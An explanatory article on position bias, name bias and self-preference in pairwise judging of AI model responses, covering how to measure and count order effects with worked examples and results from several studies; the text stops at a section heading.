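# Position bias and anonymisation in pairwise judging of AI model responses

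## What a pairwise comparison is and how order and names can distort it

A pairwise comparison is a judgment of which of two answers to the same prompt is better. Researchers and companies use it to rank AI models on open-ended tasks that have no answer key, such as drafting a letter or explaining a medical test. The judge may be a person or another AI model. Ideally the verdict would depend only on the two answers, but it can also depend on which answer the judge reads first and whose name is shown beside it.

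Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) made the effect of order widely known with *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*. They compared the answers of Vicuna-13B, a small open model, and OpenAI's ChatGPT to the 80 questions of the Vicuna benchmark, which has nine categories, including common sense, coding and mathematics. An AI judge read both answers to each question, the first under the neutral heading "Assistant 1" and the second under "Assistant 2", and scored each from 1 to 10. These two positions are called slots. The same judge then scored the same two answers with their slots exchanged, which is called an order swap. The prompt told the judge to make sure that order did not affect its judgment.

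Order still affected the judge. With ChatGPT judging, Vicuna beat ChatGPT on 2 of the 80 questions from the first slot and 66 from the second. A researcher who tried only one order would have found Vicuna either far better than ChatGPT or almost incapable of beating it. GPT-4, a stronger model, favoured the first slot instead, though less heavily. With GPT-4 judging, Vicuna won just over half of the questions from the first slot and fewer than a quarter from the second.

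| Judge | Vicuna-13B's opponent | Vicuna wins from the first slot | Vicuna wins from the second slot | Conflicting pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 2.5% | 82.5% | 66 of 80 |
| GPT-4 | ChatGPT | 51.3% | 23.8% | 37 of 80 |
| ChatGPT | Alpaca-13B | 37.5% | 90% | 42 of 80 |
| GPT-4 | Alpaca-13B | 92.5% | 92.5% | 4 of 80 |

A conflicting pair is a pair of answers for which the judge's preference changes when their order is swapped. Wang and colleagues also counted changes from a win to a tie. The lower two rows compare Vicuna with Alpaca, another early open chatbot. GPT-4 judged Vicuna so much better that their order hardly mattered, which suggests that order distorts judgments most when two answers are close in quality.

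The models in this experiment are now outdated. Vicuna-13B ranks 393rd of 427 on the text leaderboard that Arena (2026), a public site for comparing AI models, published on 22 November. Position bias persists in newer models, but to varying degrees. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports a strong lean towards the second slot in Claude Haiku 4.5 and almost none in DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

### Who judges, and what the verdicts are for

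Instead of comparing two answers, a judge can grade each one separately, which Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Generation to Judgment*, call point-wise judging. Grades are hard to keep consistent across people, since one person may give a seven to an answer that another gives a five. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), which describes the site now called Arena, gives this as the reason for asking visitors only which of two answers they prefer.

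A visitor to Arena types any prompt and receives answers from two anonymous models. The visitor then votes for one of them; the interface described in *Chatbot Arena* also had buttons for "tie" and "both are bad". According to Arena's *How It Works*, the site reveals the models' identities after the vote. Visitors can also choose two models by name, but the site excludes those votes from its public rankings, according to its *FAQ*. The site had collected about 240,000 votes by January 2024. Its text leaderboard alone now uses more than 9.2 million.

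Arena's judges are volunteers who bring their own prompts and apply their own criteria. An organisation that wants responses to its own prompts judged by its own criteria can pay crowd workers or specialists instead, but this costs much more than using a model. Wang and colleagues estimated that one person needed three minutes for each of the 80 pairs, or about $30 for the whole set at roughly the US minimum wage. GPT-4 did the same work for $2 and ChatGPT for ten cents. This price difference helps explain why pairwise comparison by AI judges has become, according to *OSCAR* (2026), a standard way to evaluate language models.

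Human verdicts are also an imperfect reference. Three members of Wang's team independently judged all 80 pairs of Vicuna and ChatGPT answers, with the order randomised, and took the majority opinion as the reference. Each of them agreed with that majority on 71.7% of the pairs on average, which slightly overstates their agreement because each person's own vote helped to form the majority. With the original prompt and randomised order, GPT-4 matched the majority verdict of win, tie or loss on 52.7% of the pairs, and ChatGPT matched it on 44.4%.

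Leaderboards are the most visible use of the verdicts, but the verdicts also guide purchases and development. A company choosing a model for its help desk can run the candidates against each other on its own customers' questions, or buy an analysis. Arena sells AI labs and other businesses evaluations that draw on its users' votes. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reported in June that these evaluations had reached $100 million in annualised revenue.

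Verdicts are also used, less visibly, to train models. Preference data consist of prompts, each with a preferred answer and a rejected one. Developers often use these data to train a reward model, which predicts the answer a judge would prefer, and then adjust the chatbot to give answers that the reward model rates highly. Li and colleagues describe AI judges supplying such data in place of people. A distorted verdict puts a model in the wrong place on a leaderboard, but in preference data it can also affect how the next model writes, most obviously if the judge favours some feature of the text, such as length.

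### From verdicts to scores

The simplest summary of many verdicts is the win rate, the share of comparisons a model wins, with a tie counted as half a win. A model with 55 wins, 10 ties and 35 losses in 100 comparisons has a win rate of (55 + 5) / 100, or 60%.

A win rate means little without the opponents, since 60% against strong models is a better result than 60% against weak ones. Nor can every model meet every other often enough for a reliable direct result: 427 models form 90,951 possible pairs. Leaderboards therefore commonly use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model that turns pairwise verdicts into one score per model. If models A and B have scores a and b, then

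P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches 1 as A's lead grows. In practice, the verdicts are known, and a computer searches for the scores that make them most probable. Only the differences between scores affect the probability, so the analyst can set one model's score to any value and measure the others from there.

Suppose A wins 60% of its comparisons with B. The odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and the gap in scores is the natural logarithm of 1.5, about 0.405. If B also wins 60% of its comparisons with C, the gap between A and C is twice as large, about 0.81. The formula then predicts that A would beat C 69% of the time, even if the two have never been compared directly.

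Arena computes its ratings with this model, and the published numbers resemble chess ratings, where a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Read as chess ratings, the scores of the two leading models on 22 November (1,527 and 1,520) mean that the leader would win about 51% of their direct comparisons. A distortion that lowered the leader's share by just over one percentage point would reverse their order.

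The formula includes only the two models' scores. If a judge favours the response shown second, and one model appears second more often than its rivals, the extra wins raise that model's score as if its responses were better. Votes won by a famous name raise a model's score in the same way.

### Position bias, named-participant bias and self-preference

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour one slot regardless of which answer is in it. ChatGPT, for example, favoured the second slot when judging its own answers against Vicuna's. When its own answers came first, it preferred Vicuna's on 66 of 80 questions, even though the names were hidden and it saw only "Assistant 1" and "Assistant 2".

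Whoever runs the comparison can balance the order by putting each model's answer first equally often, so that the bias helps each model in turn. In results from Wang and colleagues, Vicuna's share of wins differs by 49 percentage points between ChatGPT and GPT-4 as judges when Vicuna's answer comes first, and by 59 points when it comes second. Averaged over both orders, its share is 42.5% with ChatGPT as judge and 37.5% with GPT-4, a difference of five points.

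Named-participant bias is a change in the verdict caused by the name or stated source attached to an answer. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, isolated it by having ten AI models each choose 20 sentences from a pool of 200 as story ingredients. The same models then scored the selections, one at a time, on a seven-point scale. A selection scored on average 0.43 points higher when labelled "your own selection" than when labelled "another language model", whether or not the label was true.

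Swapping the order of the answers does not remove bias caused by model names, because each name moves with its answer. The organiser can instead remove the names without changing anything the judge is supposed to assess. Hiding from the judge which model wrote which answer is called blinding, or anonymisation.

Self-preference is an AI judge's tendency to rate its own model's answers higher than other judges do. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practising US physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, with the names hidden and the order randomised. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges did. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the difference was almost three places.

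A model that ranks its own answers highly may simply have written the best ones, so its rankings need to be compared with those that other judges gave the same answers. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of its rivals' answers, but the panel as a whole also ranked Opus first by a wide margin. Qwen 3.5 122B ranked its own answer above only 30.2% of its rivals' answers, yet it still placed that answer 0.73 places higher than the other judges did. This comparison controls for the quality of the answer, but it does not show which judge is right. Physicians had not finished their own review, so a model's ranking of its own answer could in principle be closer to clinical opinion than the panel's.

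This partiality seems to come mostly from the answers themselves, even when the judge knows whose they are. When Ansari and colleagues showed the names for 200 of the questions, the average self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. The likeliest causes are style, formatting and habits of reasoning that a model shares with its own output. The story-ingredient task offers some support, because the judges there saw only ready-made sentences and none of the models' own wording. Chae and colleagues found no overall self-preference in that task without labels, after allowing for the quality of the selections and the severity of each judge, and excluding two judges that gave nearly everything the same marks. They suggest, however, that a judge may have been unable to recognise its own selections, and the two tasks also differ in many other ways.

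If the bias comes from an answer's style, swapping the order and removing names won't correct it, because the style stays the same. It also isn't always clear what a fair comparison should remove. In the medical experiment, an answer twice as long tended to rank 1.31 places higher. Some of that may be a bias towards long answers, but a longer answer can also be more complete, and completeness was one of the criteria. An organiser can have a separate model rewrite every answer in a uniform style, as Chae and colleagues did with 90 research proposals in a follow-up experiment. However, the rewriting may lose or add content, and the judge then compares the rewritten texts instead of the originals.

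## How to measure a judge's position bias

To measure position bias, an organiser shows the judge every pair of answers twice, once in each order. The organiser keeps everything else the same, including the instructions, model version and settings, because changing any of them may change the bias. For this reason, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, treat any change of model, prompt or software as a new judge.

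People may remember a pair of responses when they see it again in the opposite order, but an AI judge won't if each request is separate. Jeon, Jwa and colleagues (2026), in *PARAPAIRAUDIOBENCH*, therefore swapped the order of speech recordings for their AI judges but not for their human raters. An organiser can show the two orders to different people, but some disagreements will then come from differences between the people rather than from the order.

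The judge's verdicts name slots, so the next step is to translate them into models. If the judge picks the first slot while model X stands there, it has picked X. If it picks the first slot again after the swap, it has picked model Y. When the judge must always name a winner, every pair falls into one of four groups. Suppose a judge compares X and Y on 200 prompts, with these results:

| Result over both orders | Verdict with X first | Verdict with Y first | Pairs |
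|---|---|---|---|
| X wins twice | first slot | second slot | 90 |
| Y wins twice | second slot | first slot | 50 |
| First slot wins twice | first slot | first slot | 45 |
| Second slot wins twice | second slot | second slot | 15 |

Position consistency is the share of pairs for which the judge prefers the same answer in both orders, here (90 + 50) / 200, or 70%. The other 60 are conflicting pairs, and the first slot won 45 of them, or 75%. The first slot's share of all 400 verdicts is much closer to one half, at (140 + 90) / 400, or 57.5%. The first slot wins one verdict in each of the 140 consistent pairs, because the preferred answer appears there once, and two in each of the 45 pairs in the third row.

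With 200 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for position consistency runs from about 63% to 76%. The direction of the bias is harder to attribute to chance. If the judge had no overall preference for either slot, each of the 60 conflicting pairs would be equally likely to favour either one, and a split at least as uneven as 45 to 15 would occur about once in 7,400 times. This calculation is called the exact McNemar test.

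### Repetition stability, position consistency and preference fairness

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, define three measures, which they applied to 15 AI judges. Repetition stability describes how steady the verdict is when the judge receives exactly the same request several times, with the answers in the same order. For each request, the analyst takes the share of trials that gave the most common verdict, and then averages these shares:

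RS = (1/N) × Σ (mⱼ / nⱼ)

Here N is the number of requests, nⱼ is the number of trials of request j, and mⱼ is how many of those trials gave the most common verdict. The 200 prompts in the example produce 400 requests, because each prompt is judged in both orders. Suppose the organiser sends each request a second time and the verdict changes for 16. Those 16 requests count one half each and the other 384 count 1, so repetition stability is (384 + 8) / 400, or 0.98.

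Shi and colleagues ran three trials of each request. Over three trials, a judge that tossed a coin between two slots would average 0.75 on this scale, so a low score is not close to zero.

Position consistency has the meaning already given. As a formula,

PC = (number of pairs with the same preferred answer in both orders) / n

where n is the number of valid pairs. The word "valid" matters, because judges sometimes refuse to answer or return something unreadable. Gemini 1.5 Flash reached a position consistency of 0.92 on a software benchmark where 96% of its judgments failed, a result that Shi and colleagues themselves mark as unusable. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses a stricter rule and counts a pair as changed if the output is invalid in either order.

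Preference fairness adds the direction. Let F be the number of pairs in which the first slot wins twice, and S the number in which the second slot wins twice. The calculation begins with a raw score that weights each count by its share of the conflicting pairs:

PF_raw = S × S/(F + S) − F × F/(F + S)

In the example this is 15 × 0.25 − 45 × 0.75, or −30. The raw score could range from −200, if the first slot won every time, to +200, if the second slot did. Shi and colleagues rescale that range to run from −1 to +1:

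PF = 2 × (PF_raw − min) / (max − min) − 1

The example gives 2 × (−30 + 200) / 400 − 1, or −0.15, so the judge leans towards the first slot but is far from always choosing it.

The scale is useful because the split among conflicting pairs can make a small bias look large. If only 4 of the 200 pairs conflicted and the first slot won 3 of them, its share would again be 75%, but preference fairness would be −0.01.

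The weights in the preference fairness formula cancel, since (S² − F²) / (S + F) equals S − F, so the score reduces to (S − F) / n. When the judge can't declare a tie, the score also equals 1 minus twice the first slot's share of all verdicts, here 1 − 2 × 0.575 = −0.15. In that case, it contains the same information as that share, on a different scale.

### Why the share of first-slot verdicts is not enough

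Judging each pair only once takes fewer judgements, but the first slot's win rate then mixes the advantage of the slot with the quality of the responses in it. If X always came first in the example, the first slot would win 135 of 200 comparisons, or 67.5%, but X may deserve many of those wins. For this reason, *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), which tests an AI model called JEV on political science tasks, does not compare JEV's position bias with that of earlier models that had seen each pair in a single order.

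Choosing the order at random for each pair removes this confusion on average, and the expected share in the example is then the correct 57.5%. But the share is still only a net figure. Suppose a second judge also has 60 conflicting pairs, but they split evenly, with 30 going to each slot. Its first-slot share is 50% and its preference fairness is zero, yet its verdict still changes with the order on all 60 pairs. An organiser who had each pair judged only once would find no sign of this.

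Position consistency has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't show which slot the judge favours. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, had AI judges compare 200 school texts for how easy they were to understand. GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini had almost the same position consistency, 78% and 80%, but nano favoured the first slot in 61% of the conflicting pairs and mini in 97%. On a set of student essays, both models favoured the second slot. An organiser therefore needs to measure both consistency and direction on the same kind of material as the real comparison.

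Counting winners also misses any shift too small to change the winner. If a judge gives X a 90% chance of being better when X is in the first slot and 60% when it is in the second, X wins both times despite a shift of 30 percentage points. If a judge reports probabilities, the organiser can average these shifts. *JEV versus LLMs* did this for two sets of comparisons in which similar shares of pairs changed winner after the swap, 8.8% and 8.5%. The average shift was 0.036 towards the second slot in one set and close to zero in the other.

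### Separating bias from random variation

An AI judge can give different verdicts on an identical request, because language models normally choose their words partly at random. It can therefore give conflicting verdicts on a pair of answers even when their order has no effect. Suppose a judge picks answer X over answer Y 80% of the time, whether X comes first or second. Two of its verdicts will disagree with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32%, whether or not the answers are swapped between them.

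The organiser therefore has to compare the swap with a plain repetition. Let p be the probability that X wins from the first slot and q the probability that it wins from the second. Two verdicts in opposite orders disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Two verdicts in the same order disagree with probability 2p(1 − p) when X is first and 2q(1 − q) when it is second, which averages p(1 − p) + q(1 − q). Subtracting the second result from the first leaves

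(p − q)²

The difference between the rate of conflict after a swap and the rate of change on repetition is zero only if the order of the responses has no effect. In the worked example, 30% of pairs conflict after the swap and 4% of requests change on repetition, so order accounts for the remaining 26 percentage points. The comparison has to use these rates of disagreement, not repetition stability. A stability of 0.98 over two trials means that 4% of verdicts changed, because a changed verdict lowers the score for that request by only half.

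Random variation explains little of how often JEV picks a different winner after the responses are swapped. When *JEV versus LLMs* replayed 493 identical requests, the winner changed in 1.4% of cases, about one-sixth as often as after a swap.

Two judges can change their verdicts about equally often after a swap but differ in how consistent they are when comparisons are repeated. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested judges on MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 comparisons with human verdicts. Minimax M2.7 changed its verdict after 18.1% of swaps and Qwen 3 8B after 18.9%. On repetition, Qwen scored 0.992 and Minimax 0.888, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Qwen also favoured one position much more strongly, scoring 0.192 against 0.020 for Minimax. The position scores are useful only for comparing the judges, because 0.192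 is higher than Qwen's 18.9% of changed verdicts would allow if every verdict named a winner.

Qwen's conflicts come almost entirely from order. Random variation explains more of Minimax's, and some of the rest may be order effects that favour different positions on different pairs. Taking a majority over several runs in the same order would make Minimax's verdicts more stable, but it would barely help Qwen, which would repeat the same biased choice. High repetition stability therefore doesn't rule out position bias, since a judge that always picked the first slot would be perfectly stable.

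Norman and colleagues recommend at least three runs with the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, at zero. They also turn off caching, because repeated stored replies would make the judge look perfectly stable. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) found that zero temperature reduced the variation in two OpenAI models' verdicts but did not eliminate it. If the real comparison will run at a higher temperature, the repetitions should use that temperature.

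The order of the two responses must also stay fixed across repetitions. In Yagubyan's main experiment, each judge compared the same 29 pairs 50 times, and on average 13.6% of verdicts differed from the most common one. But the order changed at random from trial to trial, so that figure combines random variation with position bias. Yagubyan calls it the "flip rate", but it is not comparable to the flip rate that Norman and colleagues report, which is the share of pairs whose verdict changes after a swap.

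### How ties hide conflicts

If ties are not allowed, a judge that finds no difference between two answers must still choose one, and it may choose by slot. Allowing ties removes many of these conflicts from the count. Suppose the judge in the example can now declare ties. Of the 60 conflicting pairs, it declares a tie in both orders on 20, and a tie in one order and a winner in the other on 25. On the remaining 15, the same slot still wins in both orders.

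The result now depends on which pairs count as inconsistent. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) counts a pair only if the same slot wins twice, which would give 15 inconsistent pairs and a consistency of 92.5%. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, also count a change between a tie and a win, which would give 40 inconsistent pairs and a consistency of 80%. Without ties, consistency was 70%. Shi and colleagues also count changes between a tie and a win, and assign each one to the slot that won when the judge named a winner.

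The gap between these rules can be even wider in real data. Usami and colleagues built 60 pairs of differently worded answers that met the same number of requirements. Qwen2.5-32B picked the same slot twice on only 5 pairs, but switched between a tie and a winner on another 21. Its inconsistency rate was 8% if only the same-slot picks count, and 43% if the switches count too. It is safest to report separate counts for the same answer twice, a tie twice, the same slot twice, and a tie in one order only.

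Ties also change the consistency rate expected by chance. A judge that ignored the answers and picked slots at random would be consistent on 50% of pairs. If it declared a tie with probability t and otherwise chose evenly between the slots, it would be consistent with probability t² + (1 − t)²/2. At 80% ties this is 66%, so a judge that often declares ties can look fairly consistent even if it ignores the answers. Ties can also create a false lean. If each slot wins 40% of the verdicts and the rest are ties, the first slot's share is ten points below 50%, although the judge favours neither slot. The organiser should therefore compare the two slots' shares with each other, not with 50%.

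A tie can be the right verdict, but a judge that often declares ties may be missing real differences. When Usami and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-32B a stricter prompt, it no longer named a winner in any pair of equally good answers. But when one answer met one more requirement than the other, it recognised the better answer in only 50% of cases, down from 94%, and declared ties in the rest. The test was small and not randomised, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. Some judges have the opposite problem and rarely declare ties. Jeon and colleagues found that GPT-4o Audio correctly declared a tie in only 3.8% of the cases where two recordings matched, or failed to match, a requested speaking style equally well.

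The tie option does allow one quick check. If both slots contain the same answer, any verdict other than a tie is an error. However, passing this check is only weak evidence that a judge is unbiased. Usami and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B declared a tie on all 40 pairs of identical, non-empty answers, but picked the same slot in both orders on 58 of 60 pairs of equally good answers with different wording. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), judges also always tied on identical plain answers, but order affected their verdicts once one of the answers displayed citations.

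### When the right answer is known

For tasks with answers that can be checked, such as mathematics problems, the organiser can measure the judge's accuracy with the correct answer always first, and again with it always second. Suppose X's answer is the correct one on all 200 prompts in the original example, without ties. The judge is right on 135 pairs (90 + 45), or 67.5%, when the correct answer comes first, and on 105 pairs (90 + 15), or 52.5%, when it comes second. This gap of 15 points is the preference fairness of −0.15 in another form. Jeon and colleagues found an average gap of 29.4 points, in favour of the second slot, for SpeechJudge-7B, a model trained to judge speech.

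Accuracy can be misleading when it is measured with the responses in only one order. The standard loading program for RewardBench, a set of 2,981 pairs with a known better response, always puts the better response first, so a judge that always picked the first response would score 100%. Norman and colleagues had to randomise the order to get a meaningful result.

Averaged over both orders, the judge in the example is right 60% of the time. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) uses a stricter measure called consistent accuracy, which counts a pair only if the judge picks the correct answer in both orders. The example judge does so on 90 of 200 pairs, or 45%. The two measures have different chance baselines, because a judge that tossed a coin would average 50% on the first and 25% on the second.

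The 50 pairs that Y wins in both orders count towards position consistency, but the judge is wrong about every one of them. These errors make up more than a third of its 140 consistent verdicts, and swapping the order would not reveal them. A judge that always preferred the longer answer would have a position consistency of 100% and a preference fairness of zero, however poor the longer answers were.

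Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, measured a similar weakness with changes other than order. They scored judges on ignoring changes that should not matter, such as length or format, and on responding to changes that should. Judges that scored 0.945 on the first test scored only 0.319 on the second.

An inconsistent judge can still produce a useful ranking. In Brocai and Becker's comparison of school texts, Gemma-3-4B preferred the same text in both orders on only 22% of pairs, and on all the others it chose whichever text came first. Yet the ranking built from its verdicts in both orders correlated with the teachers' ranking at 0.676, almost the same as the 0.691 for GPT-5.4-nano, which was consistent on 78% of pairs. Gemma could not separate texts of similar difficulty, but its verdicts on texts that differed widely in difficulty were enough to put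 most of them in roughly the right place.

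## How large position bias is, and when it is worst

Swapping the order of the two answers changes some AI judges' verdicts on fewer than one pair in ten and others' on about nine in ten. The rate depends on the judge, how similar the answers are, what the judge has to assess and how the researchers count ties.

### Fifteen judges under one procedure

Shi and colleagues tested 15 judges with the same procedure and collected more than 150,000 judgments. One part used the 80 questions of MT-Bench. Each judge compared the answers of 30 models with those of Vicuna-13B, in both orders, and had to name a winner. The other part used DevBench, a software development benchmark, where judges compared models' work with human work and could declare a tie.

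The table gives results for six of the judges. The lean is the preference fairness score, which runs from −1 (always the first slot) to +1 (always the second).

| Judge | MT-Bench consistency | MT-Bench lean | DevBench consistency | DevBench lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.83 | −0.13 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 0.89 | −0.03 |
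| GPT-4o | 0.76 | −0.12 | 0.80 | −0.12 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.66 | −0.05 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.75 |

GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were the most consistent judges on MT-Bench, both at 0.82. Claude 3 Haiku had the lowest consistency in the study, 0.23 on DevBench. Its verdict changed on 77% of pairs there when the responses swapped places, and its lean of 0.75 means nearly all of those changes favoured the second slot.

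Some conflicts come from random variation, and the repetition stability (RS) scores roughly indicate how many. With three trials per request and no ties, two repetitions of the same request disagree at a rate of 2 × (1 − RS). GPT-4's stability on MT-Bench was 0.97, which gives 6%, so order accounts for about 12 of its 18 percentage points of conflict. GPT-4o's stability rounded to 1.00, so order accounts for nearly all of its 24 points. The two judges' consistency scores are only 0.06 apart, but order affected GPT-4o about twice as much as GPT-4. These are estimates, because Shi and colleagues measured stability on a sample of the questions.

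Judges were less consistent when they saw more answers at once. GPT-3.5-Turbo picked the same answer in every order 70% of the time with pairs, but only 34% of the time with three answers in each request. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate fell from 82% to 67%. Part of the drop is due to the stricter test, because the judge has to make the same choice across three orders instead of two.

### Why close answers are the hardest case

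The best predictor of position bias is a small difference in quality between the answers. Feng and colleagues tested this by giving 13 judges two sets of answers to the same 650 questions. In the easy set, six models ranging in strength from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to the very small Llama 3.2 1B each answered every question once. In the hard set, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six answers to each question. Each judge compared every pair of answers to the same question in both orders, giving 19,500 verdicts per judge for each set.

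| Judge | Inconsistent pairs, easy set | Inconsistent pairs, hard set |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.8% | 33.1% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4% | 50.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 57.3% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 27.9% | 46.4% |

All 13 judges were less consistent on the hard set, and their average inconsistency rose from about 15% to 41%. According to the paper's abstract, its best judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, failed in nearly a quarter of difficult cases. That matches Gemini's result, but GPT-5-Chat's failure rate was much higher.

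Two checks support the claim that the hard set contained closer answers. A separate reward model gave those answers more similar scores, and people took 10.4 minutes to judge a hard pair, compared with 7.3 for an easy one. The result also doesn't seem to depend on one model's writing style. When Feng and colleagues had Qwen3-235B write the hard answers instead, the inconsistency of the one judge they retested changed only from 38.8% to 38.6%.

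Part of the increase comes from randomness in the judge's verdicts, which also grows when the answers are close. Feng and colleagues ran the judges at their default temperatures and did not subtract this randomness, so their figures are an upper limit on the effect of order.

Shi and colleagues also found that judges were more consistent when the quality gap was large, but their definition of the gap guarantees part of this result. They measured it as the distance between a model's win rate and 50%, with each conflicting pair counted as half a win. If W is the share of pairs that the model wins in both orders and L the share it loses in both, then

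gap = |W − L| / 2

Consistency is at least W + L, so the gap cannot exceed half the consistency. A judge with conflicting verdicts on 60% of pairs could not produce a gap above 20 percentage points, however different the answers were. Feng and colleagues avoided this problem by fixing the two sets of answers before the judges saw them. Early results from Wang and colleagues show a similar pattern, with order mattering less when Vicuna faced the much weaker Alpaca.

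Most of the pairs in Shi and colleagues' study were fairly easy, and at least 12 of the 15 judges agreed on more than half of them. Eight or more judges departed from the most common verdict on fewer than 2% of pairs, and these hard pairs also tended to show the most position bias. A good average score on a mixed benchmark can therefore be weak evidence of how a judge will handle two closely matched responses.

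Close contests are common in practice. A buyer usually compares the two or three best candidates. Developers who use a judge to produce preference data often have it choose between several answers from one model, the situation the hard set imitates.

### Recent judges on nearly identical answers

Two benchmarks from 2026 compare answers that are even more alike. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied where to put an advertisement in a chatbot's answer. They made four versions of each answer, each with the same advertisement at a different point, and compared the versions in pairs, once with the advertisement labelled as sponsored and once without a label. Eight AI judges answered six questions about each pair, such as which version read more naturally and which they preferred overall. They could declare a tie.

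When the order was swapped, the judges gave inconsistent verdicts in 31.4% of cases on average. The table's first column averages over all six questions and both labelling conditions. The other two columns show how often the judge chose the version shown first on the overall-preference question, excluding ties.

| Judge | Verdicts changed by the swap | First-slot share, ad labelled | First-slot share, ad unlabelled |
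|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 | 24.4% | 47.3% | 43.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 24.5% | 49.4% | 49.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 26.1% | 47.2% | 48.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27.9% | 37.2% | 35.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.0% | 41.6% | 41.0% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36.7% | 38.6% | 39.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36.7% | 54.1% | 58.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 44.1% | 35.7% | 36.9% |

Most of these judges favoured the second slot. GPT-5.4 was almost neutral overall, yet swapping the order still changed about a quarter of its verdicts. How often the swap changed a verdict also depended heavily on the question. With labelled advertisements, it changed 12.7% of GPT-5.4's verdicts on which version read more naturally, but 51.6% of its verdicts on which advertisement it would be more likely to click.

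Mazur (2026), an independent developer of AI benchmarks, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each make the same requested change to a short story, and judges compared the two edited versions in both orders. The April release covered 193 pairs and 27 judges, according to *Ingest* (2026), a set of notes on its data. Instead of choosing a version, judges could declare a tie or report that they had too little information.

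Among pairs where a judge named a winner in both orders, the median judge changed its choice on 44.8%. Choosing at random would produce a change on 50%. GPT-5.4, with its reasoning setting on high, had the highest rate, 66.3%. A rate that far above 50% is hard to explain by random choice and points to a strong preference for one slot. GPT-5.4 had also written one of the two versions in every pair, so whenever it changed its choice, the slot outweighed any preference for its own version.

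Across the 27 judges, the story in the first slot won 63.3% of the time on average. It also scored an average of 0.26 points higher on a seven-point scale.

These rates apply to a narrow kind of material. *Ingest* reports that every pair came from the same two editing models and that nearly all the stories belonged to one general category. Small cues can decide the verdict when two texts differ by only a few phrases, so the same judges would probably be more consistent on answers that differ in substance.

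### Why the published figures do not form a ranking

The studies used different material and counted different things, so the judge with the lowest figure is not necessarily the least biased.

| Study | What the judges compared | Ties allowed | What the percentage measures | Lowest and highest judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, MT-Bench | 30 models' answers with Vicuna-13B's | No | Conflicts among all valid pairs | 18% to 43% |
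| Feng and colleagues, easy set | Answers from six unequal models | Yes | Changes among all pairs, including to or from a tie | 7% to 28% |
| Feng and colleagues, hard set | Answers from one model | Yes | Same as above | 25% to 57% |
| Ai and colleagues | One answer with an advertisement in different places | Yes | Same as above, over six questions per pair | 24% to 44% |
| Mazur | Two edits of the same story | Yes | Changes among pairs with a winner in both orders | 20% to 66% |

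Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs in both orders. It picks the same answer twice on 60 pairs, declares a tie twice on 10, picks the same slot twice on 12, and declares a tie in only one order on 18. Feng et al. and Ai et al. would count the last two groups as inconsistent, which is 30 of 100 pairs, or 30%. Mazur leaves out every pair with a tie in either order, so the same judge changes its choice on 12 of 72 pairs, or 17%.

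*BayesJudge* had three judges compare pairs of news summaries in both orders, at a temperature of zero. It uses yet another denominator, since its published percentages cover only the pairs it classes as biased. Of all 1,000 pairs, the second slot won in both orders on 79% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 27% for GPT-4o-mini. The published figures, 87% and 83%, are much closer because they are shares of each judge's biased pairs, which numbered 908 for Haiku and 329 for GPT-4o-mini.

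The change is larger still for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The second slot won twice on 48% of its biased pairs, but there were only 142 such pairs, or 7% of the full sample. The percentages in *BayesJudge* describe the direction of a judge's conflicts, so readers need the counts to see how common those conflicts are.

Frequent ties can also make a judge look steadier than it is. In Mazur's benchmark, Xiaomi's MiMo V2 Pro had the lowest rate of changed winners, at 19.8%, but it named a winner in both orders on only 54.9% of pairs. Mazur considers DeepSeek V3.2 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Pro better judges because they combined low rates of changed winners with many clear verdicts.

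Ties had a similar effect in the advertising study. When Ai and colleagues asked which version of an answer with an unlabelled advertisement was more helpful, Gemini 3.1 Pro declared a tie 91% of the time, and the swap changed 12% of its verdicts. GPT-5.4 declared a tie 3% of the time, and the swap changed 26% of its verdicts. Gemini may have been right to call ties, since the useful part of the answer was the same in both versions. But its low rate on this question doesn't show that it would resist the effect of order if it had to choose. It rarely declared a tie on overall preference, and there the swap changed about 30% of its verdicts.

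### Length matters little, but the task matters a lot

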